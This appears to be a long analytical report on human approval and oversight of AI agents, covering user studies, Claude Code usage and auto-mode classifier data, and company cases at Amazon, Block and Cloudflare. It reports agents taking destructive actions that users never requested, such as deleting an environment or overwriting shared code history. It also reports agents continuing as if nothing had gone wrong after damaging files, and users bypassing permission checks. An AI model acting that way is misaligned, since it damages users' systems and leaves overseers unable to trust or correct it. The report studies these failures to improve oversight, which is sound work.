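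In the first study, employees of a large technology firm ran three tasks at the same time. The agent had to add a pizza to an online order, list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The person and agent together got the pizza task wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipe task in five of ten and the aquarium task in ten of twelve, excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

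Participants found the record wordy and repetitive, and they missed small errors that changed the result. One person had added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order. The record listed all three items as in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. On the recipe task, the agent usually failed to scroll down to the site's section of appetiser recipes, an omission that is hard to discover from a record of what the agent did.

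The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants found errors at the lowest rate with a flowchart of the agent's process, which was also the format they liked least. They found errors at the highest rate with a specification of what the task required, which they liked most. A summary built around citations came between the two. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent had followed a reasonable process.

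For the third study, the researchers combined these lessons in a new display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They measured its effects in Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between averages in standard deviations and corrects for small samples.

| Outcome with the new display | Effect (Hedges' g) |
|---|---|
| Time to find errors | 0.65 lower |
| Accuracy of the final judgment | 0.18 higher, not a meaningful change |
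| Confidence that the agent was right, when participants missed its error | 0.85 higher |

The study had only twelve people, so it could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. The higher confidence is still worrying, because a confident approver has less reason to keep checking.

The two earlier studies suggest why the display made people faster without making them clearly more accurate. A tidy account helps a reviewer find the relevant step sooner, but it doesn't supply a source the agent failed to open, and it can make a faulty process look sound. Participants' idea of a correct answer also shifted during the work, which no display can fully fix.

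Alder's manager would probably learn little from a clearer sentence saying that the supplier's bank details are valid. The approval screen would be more useful if it showed evidence that did not come from the agent, such as the bank details already on file and the clerk's note of the phone call.

### When a human approver makes results worse

People usually justify a human approver by comparing a person using AI with a person working alone. Khosravi and Huo (2026) argue in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* that a firm should keep a workflow that combines a person and AI only if it also outperforms the AI working alone. Otherwise, the firm would get better results by removing the person.

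Khosravi and Huo reanalysed two medical studies in which clinicians judged images with and without AI support. The data cover 8,723 readings in six settings, where a reading is one clinician's judgement of one case. They scored each stated probability as 1 minus the squared error, so probabilities closer to the truth scored higher. A clinician who puts the chance of melanoma at 80% scores 0.96 if the patient has it and 0.36 if not.

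| Setting | Readings | Clinician with AI, compared with clinician alone | Clinician with AI, compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, design 2, no patient history | 1,980 | +0.006 | −0.018 |
| Chest X-ray, design 2, with history | 1,977 | +0.002 | −0.014 |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, no patient history | 875 | +0.019 | −0.025 |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, with history | 875 | +0.011 | −0.016 |
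| Melanoma, AI support | 1,508 | +0.084 | −0.021 |
| Melanoma, AI support with explanations | 1,508 | +0.071 | −0.033 |

In all six settings, clinicians with AI scored better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone. Two of the six gains over clinicians alone were too small to distinguish from chance. The shortfalls against the AI alone were more consistent, each about two to three times its standard error. Explanations didn't help in the melanoma study. If anything, the gain was smaller with them.

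An older review of 106 experiments, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite, similarly found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Many of those experiments predate current models, so they are mainly useful for showing that the problem isn't new.

A person can make a good system worse by changing answers that were already right. Let p be the agent's error rate, q the catch rate and f the share of correct proposals that the approver wrongly changes. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

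p × q > (1 − p) × f

If 20 of 1,000 invoices are wrong and the manager catches 41% of those errors, the review removes about eight. If the manager also spoils 1% of the 980 correct invoices, that adds about ten new errors, leaving Alder with about 22 instead of 20. If the agent improves until only one invoice in 1,000 is wrong, and the manager still catches 41% of errors, the review will add more errors than it removes if the manager spoils more than about one correct invoice in 2,400.

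This leaves out how much harm each error does. Wrongly disputing ten prices may be worth it to stop one payment of $18,480 to a thief. The balance also changes when the approver knows something the agent doesn't, for example when a clerk has read the same email as the agent but has also just spoken to the supplier.

The medical results don't show that approval is useless. The clinicians gave their own judgment after seeing the AI's, rather than approving a proposed action. The data come from studies of image reading, not from hospitals using the AI in ordinary care. Some clinicians also judged the same case more than once, so an earlier reading could have influenced a later one.

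Khosravi and Huo found the opposite pattern in a coding benchmark designed for collaboration. The agent alone passed 0.67% of the tests, people alone passed 18.89%, and the two together passed 31.11%. The result is weak evidence about agents that are usually right, because this agent almost always failed alone and so left plenty for a person to contribute.

Alder would have to measure its own case. Once the agent and manager work together, Alder sees only their joint result, so it would need to repeat some invoices with a clerk alone and some with the agent alone. Khosravi and Huo propose a rule for choosing which ones. The firm first tries all three arrangements in a small pilot. It then repeats a task with higher probability if the missing result is harder to predict, and with lower probability if the task costs more to repeat. A task that costs four times as much gets half the probability,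 within set limits. Under the rule, the firm also spends more on whichever comparison is harder to settle.

In 77.1% of simulated trials where one comparison was clearly harder, the rule correctly identified the combined workflow as best, compared with 65.1% for a standard sampling method with the same budget. When the two comparisons were equally hard, the rule was correct less often than the standard method (39.1% against 44.4%). Alder could make its agent-only comparison with little extra work by saving each proposal before the manager changes it, but the comparison with a clerk alone would take up staff time.

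### Approval as a way to assign responsibility

An approver who doesn't improve accuracy might still be worth having, because an agent can't answer for the result and a customer or auditor needs someone to question. This argument is a serious reply to the clinical evidence, but it depends on whether approval makes people responsible and whether they have enough control to be held responsible fairly.

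Most approvers seem to feel responsible. In Wiles and colleagues' full sample, managers who heard the tool story assigned 59% of the accountability to themselves and 14% to the AI. Those who heard the human-employee story assigned themselves a similar share, so the accountability given to the AI came mainly out of the team's share. But the managers who heard the tool story caught only 41% of the errors, so feeling responsible evidently isn't enough to make a review reliable.

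Other people may hold the approver even more responsible. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) warns that pairing an employee with AI can make others see that employee as the main person responsible, even when this is unwarranted. This can coexist with the blame-shifting in Wiles and colleagues' subgroup, because an approver may privately blame ALEX-3 while everybody else blames the approver.

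The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a similar arrangement a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs a collision. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) applies the idea to agents, arguing that naming one human owner may shift blame from the companies that build and deploy an agent to an employee who could not fully inspect it or easily stop it.

Approvers have more control in some workplaces than in others. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), an interview study of workers in healthcare, finance and management, found that clinicians kept the final decision and that questioning the AI was part of their job. In the management cases, organisations expected workers to follow the system and required them to justify any departure from it. Having to explain refusals but not approvals gives managers a reason to approve. According to SmarterArticles, the study interviewed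 16 workers, which is enough to show that these arrangements exist but not how common they are.

Nobody in Wiles and colleagues' experiment had to answer for a real loss, so the experiment can't show whether making a named person responsible would lead reviewers to catch a larger share of errors. A firm could test this by telling a randomly chosen half of its approvers that a colleague will later ask them to explain a sample of their decisions, then comparing how many known errors each half stops.

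Accountability is also a weaker argument for approval than it first appears, because someone must answer for the agent but doesn't have to approve each action. Alder's manager could answer for the 2% price tolerance and the error rate in a monthly sample, since the manager can control both. The clerk who phones a supplier could answer for the bank details.

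## Usage records of agents at work

In the experiments, researchers planted errors and could count how many the approvers missed. They can rarely do this with logs of ordinary work, but the logs show what people do when nobody is testing them. The most detailed logs come from Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic for writing and changing software. Until August 2026, Claude Code required the user's approval by default before running a command or changing a file, so Anthropic has a very large record of people giving approval.

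### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 or more used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. A set of notes on the study, *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, reports that they interrupted around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is the work an agent does between an instruction and its next stop.

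Auto-approval and interruptions can rise together because auto-approval removes the prompts at which a user could refuse a step. In an invented example, the agent starts to go wrong in ten of every 100 turns. A user who approves each step refuses one in eight of those turns and interrupts in one. A user on auto-approval interrupts in six. Interruptions rise from one to six, but the number of errors stopped falls from nine to six.

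Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* interprets the pattern as a sign that users get better at judging when to step in. That may well be true, but the interruption rate can't show it without a count of the turns that went wrong.

Experience may not fully explain the increase in auto-approval. Anthropic notes that some people may have been changing a default they disliked. The comparison also covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted more automation from the start.

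Interrupting an agent works best when someone is watching and the action can be reversed. The median turn lasted 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, and few people would watch a screen for that long.

The agent can also escalate decisions itself. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. This helps when the agent recognises that it is unsure, but not when it confidently takes a wrong action.

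### What a 97% approval rate proves

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users accepted 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval before starting work. Anthropic doesn't explain the increase in accepted prompts, which could reflect better agents, less attentive users or a different mix of tasks.

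A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people have stopped checking. If Alder's agent gets 2% of invoices wrong, a perfect approver would approve 98% of its proposals. An approver who refused 2% at random would have the same approval rate but catch almost none of the errors. Anthropic concedes that most approval prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, although it thinks many users approve them by reflex.

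The figure for plans is suggestive because it shows that the same people do refuse things. But someone may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, whereas a permission prompt covers one command in work they have already requested. Even a careful user would probably reject far more plans than commands.

Users' settings are better evidence that they find permission prompts a burden. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered nearly any command the agent might run. About 62% of users had at least once bypassed permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. A firm whose written policy requires a person to approve every command could therefore have many employees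 who no longer see the approval requests.

### Planting a dangerous command

To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. They refused the command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automated approver, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

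| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through. Adding the testers as a second check after auto mode would have raised the overall catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they missed most of the same errors.

The testers also did worse later in a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Turan's simulation had to assume a decline of this kind. Anthropic's figures don't prove that the prompts caused it, because the people who reached their fiftieth prompt may have been the fastest clickers all along. Randomly assigning when the dangerous command appeared would separate the two explanations, provided that both slow and fast workers saw enough prompts.

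Code review, in which a colleague reads a change before it goes into the product, provides another sign of fatigue. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* cites a 2026 study, *Habituation at the Gate*, of more than 11,000 reviews of agents' code. With longer use, approvals rose by 14.5 percentage points and comments on particular lines fell by 22%. Reviewers may have been paying less attention, or the agents' code may have needed fewer corrections.

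The testers' catch rate of 13.6% is much worse than the 41% that managers achieved in Wiles and colleagues' experiment. Those managers had 20 minutes set aside for reviewing documents, whereas a permission prompt interrupts someone doing something else. The testers also worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so people might be more careful with their employer's database. Still, if an approver at Alder caught 13.6% of errors, a $6 review would be worth it only when an error would cost more than about $2,200. If the approver caught 5%, the threshold would be $6,000.

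### An approval rule run by software

Auto mode sorts an agent's actions much as a written approval rule would. The agent can read files and search the code without a check. It can also edit files inside the project folder without one, because users can inspect and reverse those edits. A second AI model, called the classifier, checks most other actions unless a user's narrow rule allows them.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't influence the classifier towards approval. A fast first check favours blocking and flags 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second check reduces that rate to 0.4%. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the case goes to the user.

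When Anthropic tested an early version of the classifier on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what employees wanted, it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. For example, one user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, but had not given it permission to overwrite the code's shared history. A human approver could make this mistake too, but the person who gave the instruction is well placed to know what it meant.

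Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, as Anthropic advises for major changes to live systems. Another AI model graded the harm, and the data exclude sessions that the safety systems failed to flag.

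Anthropic benefits if customers let its agents run for longer, which is a reason for others to repeat the tests. But it does publish unfavourable results about auto mode, and it says the classifier reduces risk without eliminating it.

The change of default also shows that a firm's approval rule can change without the firm deciding anything. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Team plan began in auto mode unless an administrator or user had already set a different default. Enterprise customers at first had to opt in. A small firm that had never chosen a setting therefore got a new approval rule from its vendor, which is a form of the stacked delegation that *Behavioural feasible set* describes.

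### Prompts that hide the effect

Some approvers fail because the approval prompt doesn't tell them what will happen. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents mishandling files between February 2024 and March 2026 in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Of these, 158 were incidents with confirmed harm, 49 were demonstrated attacks and 83 were weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm.

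Problems with user review played a part in 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, and some reports had both problems. One user asked Codex, OpenAI's agent, to replace a word in a file. The prompt showed a dense script of several commands that changed "hello" to "replaced". The user approved it and told Codex not to ask again about that editing command, which can alter any file the agent can reach.

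A short command can be just as opaque. One that runs a project's set-up script looks routine, but the script may contain anything. An approver could read every word of the prompt without learning that the script would copy a password file, so neither closer attention nor a named approver would fix the problem.

In 40% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether recovery was possible, nobody could fully recover the files or secrets involved. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases. These percentages don't indicate how often agents damage files, because people seldom post public reports when nothing goes wrong. User review was the least common of the three groups of causes, behind the AI model, which contributed to 168 reports, and the software that connects the model to the computer, which contributed to 218.

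Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that moves most approvals to the end of a task. It holds the agent's changes in a temporary copy, lists the affected files, and waits for the user to accept or discard the changes. It asks the user before the agent reads sensitive files, because reading a secret can't be undone. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents used the record of changes to find and reverse the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes remained in the temporary copy, where a user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS required fewer interactions with the user and matched the usual success rate of 99%.

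Alder could apply the same idea to its payments. The approval prompt could show the manager an effect, such as a list of the suppliers whose bank details have changed since their last payment, instead of a command such as "payment batch 114". The list would probably be shorter.

### When reviewers can't keep up

Finished work still needs review after needless prompts are removed, and agents can produce a lot of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, and merging adds it to the product.

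The company reached the target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. In their preferred comparison, which allows for changes affecting everyone in the same month, He and colleagues attribute an increase by a factor of about 1.46 to AI. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so this estimate is uncertain too.

Total pull requests more than tripled, partly because more people were writing code. The number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled.

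| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |

Reviewers did no less than before, although the percentages fell. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 by April 2026. If the shares in the table apply to those dates, the number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment, which suggests that people could do only a fairly fixed amount of careful reviewing.

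Even so, the share of changes that developers later reversed and the rate of follow-up fixes both stayed flat. The automated reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, or the lost human reviews may not have been preventing many errors. Some damage may also take longer to appear. Because the total number of changes grew so much, the company still reversed about three times as many as before. These figures also don't measure whether colleagues still understand the code, which they partly learn by reviewing it.

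This company nearly meets the test that would count against the necessity version of the redesign claim. Its output rose with no increase in the share of visible errors, and the gains followed each developer's use of AI more closely than the date of the mandate. The company shifted to automated review within months of the mandate, while use was still growing, much as the discovery version would predict. However, it had changed how it measured people before most of them started using the tools, and the new target prompted many to start. The target counted merged changes but gave no credit for careful review, an imbalance similar to the one in Alibaba's pay scheme.

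Starting to use AI was associated with 44% more pull requests in code repositories created since 2022 and 12% more in older ones, and the smaller increase could have been due to chance. The older repositories resemble the older factories that McElheran and colleagues studied, although the newer repositories also used more modern technology.

Other developers describe similar pressure in *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses. In it, 77.8% said that more pull requests needed review since AI-written ones had become common in their projects, and 57.7% said the increase was moderate or significant. These are people's impressions, but they are consistent with the company's logs.

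People also spend time helping agents before there is anything to review. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents finish research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35% (figures from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026).

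The kind of work made an even larger difference. Agents succeeded without help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce an AI model), but 25% of the time at writing the software that runs finished models for users. A rule that let agents take any task under four hours would treat both kinds of work the same. Even when agents finish without help, someone still has to check which results are good.

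### Finance, hiring and customer service

Nearly all these records concern software development, where mistakes are unusually easy to catch and undo. Developers can run automatic tests, keep earlier versions and try a change on a copy before customers see it. The person approving an agent's command is usually the person who asked for the work. In accounts payable, segregation of duties forbids the same person from requesting and approving a payment, and no automatic test of the payment file can establish that a new bank account belongs to the supplier.

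Anthropic found early use of agents in healthcare, finance and cybersecurity, and most of the actions it recorded were low-risk and reversible. But its records from outside Claude Code list actions one at a time, and Anthropic says it can't tell from them how separate actions combine. This is a serious limitation in finance, where changing a supplier's bank details and paying an invoice are each routine, but an agent that does both in the same afternoon may have sent money to a fraudster.

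Hiring has nothing like a revert rate. If an agent rejects a good applicant, the firm never sees how that person would have done the job, so the agent could make many errors while the firm records very few. In customer service at Alibaba, dissatisfied customers often triggered no alarm and didn't come back to complain. Measuring only reversals and repeat contacts would make both hiring and customer service agents look better than they are.

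Anthropic's customer story *Running auto mode in production* describes Garner Health, a healthcare technology company that gave Claude Code to all 550 employees and connected the tool to its sales, customer-support and data systems. The company's platform engineering manager and most of his colleagues use auto mode in every session. The story mentions that maintaining lists of approved commands is tedious, but gives no error count for the support or sales work.

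The decline in attention seems more likely to carry over than the rates of auto-approval or reversal, because it depends on people facing many harmless requests, but it would still vary with the job. Alder's agent handles about 140 invoices per working day, and a manager approving all of them would face more requests than Anthropic's testers had seen when their catch rate fell to 5%. A manager who approved only the few with new bank details might stay alert, especially if the clerk's phone call sometimes uncovered a fraud.

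## Case reports from companies

Anthropic's usage records cover millions of approvals but contain little about how a single bad action leads to an outage. Two episodes at Amazon provide more detail, although Amazon and the press disagree about both.

### A deleted environment in December 2025

In mid-December 2025, a cost-tracking tool at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, stopped working for 13 hours. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change the system, and Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the tool ran. This account comes from GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter.

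Amazon confirmed the interruption but blamed "misconfigured access controls". It said that only one of its 39 regions had lost the tool and that no customer had asked about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had been using "a role with broader permissions than expected". A role is a set of permissions, and Kiro apparently inherited the engineer's role.

Both accounts can be true, because the role made the deletion possible and the agent chose it. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, but a person might not have chosen such a drastic repair.

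By default, Kiro prompts the user for authorisation before acting. Amazon's statement doesn't make clear whether the engineer approved the deletion or had turned the prompts off. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests the prompts were off. Even with them on, the engineer who wanted the repair would also have been its approver. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, so a second person's approval probably wasn't required before. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't define a "peer" or specify whether the rule covers an agent's access.

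The Financial Times also reported a second AI-related outage. Amazon called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event happened elsewhere in Amazon.

### The retail outages of March 2026

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites Financial Times reporting that Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in one week of March 2026. For two incidents that month, NDTV relays figures that Business Insider took from internal documents. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost 120,000 orders. The documents listed Q, Amazon's AI assistant, as one of the causes. On 5 March, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders after someone changed the live system without following the formal documentation and approval process.

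Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI" because its systems had let a user's error spread too far. This is hard to accept in full, since the AI's advice led to the error, but the engineer could have made the same mistake by reading the wiki directly. An engineer who opens the page can at least see how old it is, while an AI tool's confident answer may leave that out.

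The biggest dispute is about what Amazon did next. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, senior vice-president Dave Treadwell wrote in a briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Amazon denied this to Fortune (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). It also said in a public statement that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false.

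However, the documents that Business Insider obtained describe a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 critical systems. Engineers changing those systems needed two people to review their work and had to use an internal documentation and approval tool. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports both the reset and the denial. Both could be accurate, because the reset applied to every change to a critical system, not just those involving AI. Such a rule may also be better than one specific to AI, since the damage from a bad change depends more on the system than on who or what drafted the change.

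That doesn't explain the sentence in Treadwell's note. The Financial Times also saw two versions of a document for the meeting, and the later one no longer named AI-assisted changes as a factor in the incidents. Whoever removed the reference may have been correcting a mistake or hiding something embarrassing. Despite the denial, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* and Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* both present the senior sign-off rule as fact. Wharton also recommends senior review of AI-assisted changes in critical areas, so other firms might copy a rule that Amazon says it never introduced.

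| Event | What happened | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025, cost tool | An agent deleted and rebuilt an environment | The permissions were too broad, and probably no second person had to approve |
| March 2026, the retail incident involving AI | An engineer followed AI advice based on an old wiki | The documentation was out of date, and one error could spread too far |
| 5 March 2026, retail site | A change went live outside the formal process | An approval rule existed, but people could bypass it |

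Senior sign-off would have helped with some of these failures more than others. A senior engineer who trusted the same wiki might have approved the same mistake. Amazon already had an approval process on 5 March, and a stricter one would not have helped if people could still bypass it. Narrower permissions would have prevented the December deletion even if nobody had been paying attention. None of these fixes requires new reporting lines, though somebody has to be responsible for keeping the wiki up to date.

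Staffing may have mattered too. Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October and another 16,000 in January. The Financial Times reported that several engineers blamed job cuts for a rise in urgent incidents, which Amazon disputes. If the engineers are right, the cuts made Amazon's use of AI riskier.

### Block: three roles and 40% fewer people

Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, has gone further than most firms in restructuring around AI. In February 2026, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that the company would cut its workforce from more than 10,000 people to fewer than 6,000.

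Dorsey and Botha, in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, argue that managers mainly exist to pass information up and down, and that AI can now do this using the company's messages, code and documents. They want the company to have only three roles and no permanent middle management. Individual contributors build and operate things. Directly responsible individuals each own a problem, such as the loss of one type of merchant, perhaps for 90 days, and can draw people from other teams. Player-coaches develop other people's skills while still doing the work.

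The actual changes at Block are less dramatic so far. In *Jack Dorsey*, a podcast from the venture-capital firm Sequoia, Dorsey said there were at most about five people between him and any employee. He wanted to cut that to two or three by the end of the year and, ideally, to none. Staff still reported to player-coaches, although he hoped to make coaching an assignment instead of a reporting line. Botha is a partner at Sequoia and sits on Block's board, so neither man is a neutral judge of the plan.

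According to Le Fil IA's *Repenser l'organisation des entreprises pour l'ère des agents autonomes* (2026), an AI-written summary of a panel discussion, Block executive Owen Jennings said that engineering, product, design and sales now work together on capabilities shared by three brands. He said the change came when agents became able to write production code in complex systems. If so, Block redesigned in response to what the technology could already do, which fits the discovery version better than the necessity version.

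Jennings said Block released about three times as many Square features in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. Block (2026) told shareholders that production code changes per engineer had risen more than 2.5 times between January and mid-April. Block made the job cuts between those dates, so the two averages cover different groups of engineers. If it mostly kept the engineers who made the most changes, the average would have risen even if nobody had worked faster. Counts of changes and features also don't measure their quality.

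Gross profit per employee is harder to inflate by splitting work into smaller pieces, but it depends heavily on headcount. Fortune (2026) reported that Block made roughly $750,000 per employee in 2024 and $1 million in 2025, and was targeting about $2 million for 2026. Block now forecasts $12.63 billion in gross profit for 2026, which would be about $1.26 million per person with 10,000 employees and $2.1 million with 6,000. Most of the doubling therefore comes from employing fewer people.

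Block's business still kept growing after the job cuts. Gross profit rose 24% in the last quarter before the cuts (SiliconANGLE, 2026) and 22% in the third quarter of 2026. This is consistent with AI having taken over much of the laid-off employees' work, but also with Block having employed more people than it needed. Dorsey wrote in 2023 that the company's growth had "far outpaced the growth of our business and revenue".

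Amrita Ahuja, Block's finance chief, rejects that explanation. She told Fortune that gross profit per employee was about $500,000 in 2019 and stayed roughly there while the workforce grew to around 13,000. So Block didn't become less efficient as it hired, but a software company might expect profit per employee to rise as it grows. The later improvement also began before the 2026 reorganisation. Block (2025) had credited "functionalization", a reorganisation by function, as a key driver of its efficiency gains since 2022. That supports the idea that structure matters, but it is weaker evidence on whether AI agents need a new structure.

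Munis (2026) notes that other firms had been removing managers for years. Block also had a financial reason to emphasise AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Block's shares rose from $54.53 to nearly $69 in after-hours trading when it announced the cuts, although the strong quarterly results it published at the same time may also have contributed.

Dorsey had argued for one large cut because repeated rounds destroy morale and trust. In November, Block cut more jobs, including some in customer operations and risk operations, according to Business Insider reporting summarised by the entertainment site Baller Alert in *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*. The internal notice mentioned "better tools" for routine tasks but not AI specifically. Block was still moving responsibilities and reporting lines nine months after the large cut, so its redesign was evidently unfinished. Dorsey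 and Botha had warned that parts of it would probably break.

Block is also a weaker test of delegation than its publicity suggests. On the podcast, both men denied that AI makes most of the company's decisions. In their essay, they reserve ethical, unfamiliar and high-stakes decisions for people. But they also imagine a system that detects when a restaurant is running short of cash, puts together a loan and offers it before the owner asks. That system would be making lending decisions, and somebody would have to answer for a bad loan that no product manager had designed.

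### Cloudflare: removing functions and adding builders

Cloudflare, an internet-infrastructure company, combines restructuring with experiments by staff. Its strategy chief, Stephanie Cohen, said on the same panel as Jennings that the company had to remove entire functions before work really changed. Cloudflare also appointed an AI "champion" in each team, often someone who was already experimenting, and ran low-pressure workshops.

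*Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes a more bottom-up account from Cloudflare's president, Michelle Zatlyn, who said that thousands of employees can now build software and that the best builders come from unexpected places. If managers couldn't predict who those builders would be, they couldn't have assigned the roles correctly in advance.

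Neither executive quantified what Cloudflare gained from removing functions. Cohen mentioned automations that nobody had previously had time to build, but interns built them, and Cloudflare hired 1,111 interns this year. That many extra people would probably have cleared some of the backlog under the old structure too.

### Organisation charts that record authority

Ahuja expects agents to appear on more companies' organisation charts. In Wiles and colleagues' experiment, calling an agent an employee seemed to weaken review at firms that already did this. A chart could instead show what each person and agent has the power to do.

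*Here's what the AI-native org chart could look like* (Stoller, 2026) describes an org chart proposed by Paul Cheek of MIT. It would show who can use which systems, who can spend from which budgets and whom to consult on each project, and it would change whenever the firm added or retired an AI agent. Cheek has built a prototype but hasn't found a company that uses such a chart. He also promotes a finding that AI-literate executives achieve 78% stronger "AI execution", but it comes from his own research institute and isn't based on a test of the chart.

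The idea would suit Alder Pumps. An ordinary chart might show its invoice agent as a box under the accounts-payable manager, whereas Cheek's would have lines from the agent to "change bank details" and "release payment", showing that one system held both powers. A spending limit on each line would serve much of the purpose of a delegation-of-authority schedule.

Such a chart could mislead if it were drawn from people's expectations. In the December outage, the engineer's role had broader permissions than Amazon expected, so the chart would have contained the same mistake. The firm would need to generate it from the permissions its systems actually enforce. Block's Buzz, a workspace released in July 2026, provides part of what this would require. According to PYMNTS's *Dorsey's Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees* (2026), agents join as members, and Buzz logs every action under the agent's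 own identity. Separate identities let a firm give an agent fewer powers than the person it works for.

### Reversals, and gains without much restructuring

The best-known reversal is at Klarna, a payments company. Paul Roetzer, the head of the AI consultancy SmarterX, says that Klarna cut its customer-service staff aggressively after declaring that it no longer needed them, then decided a year later that it did. Roetzer blames firms that make such cuts without the necessary systems and change management. This is a passing remark from someone who advises companies on AI, so it doesn't establish why Klarna changed course. But Klarna also reorganised early, cutting staff before it knew which customers the AI would serve badly, which suggests that it should have waited longer.

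Companies have also abandoned flat structures for reasons unrelated to AI. Brian Halligan, who hosted Dorsey's podcast interview, abolished organisation charts and job titles at his software company, HubSpot, then restored them after about nine months. Dorsey and Botha list similar difficulties at Spotify, Zappos and Valve. They think those firms lacked a technology that could coordinate people without managers. Their hypothesis is reasonable, but Block has been testing it for less than a year.

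Good cases of firms that gained without restructuring are scarce, perhaps because companies that only introduced new software have little to present at conferences. Alphabet's finance chief told investors in February that agents wrote about half of the company's code and that it was deploying agents to pay and reconcile invoices. The remarks, as quoted in The Stack, include no error rate and no account of what happened to the invoice clerks. The software company that He and colleagues studied, where output per developer doubled, is a better-documented case, but it had also changed a target and automated much of its code review.

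### Procedures for an AI shopkeeper

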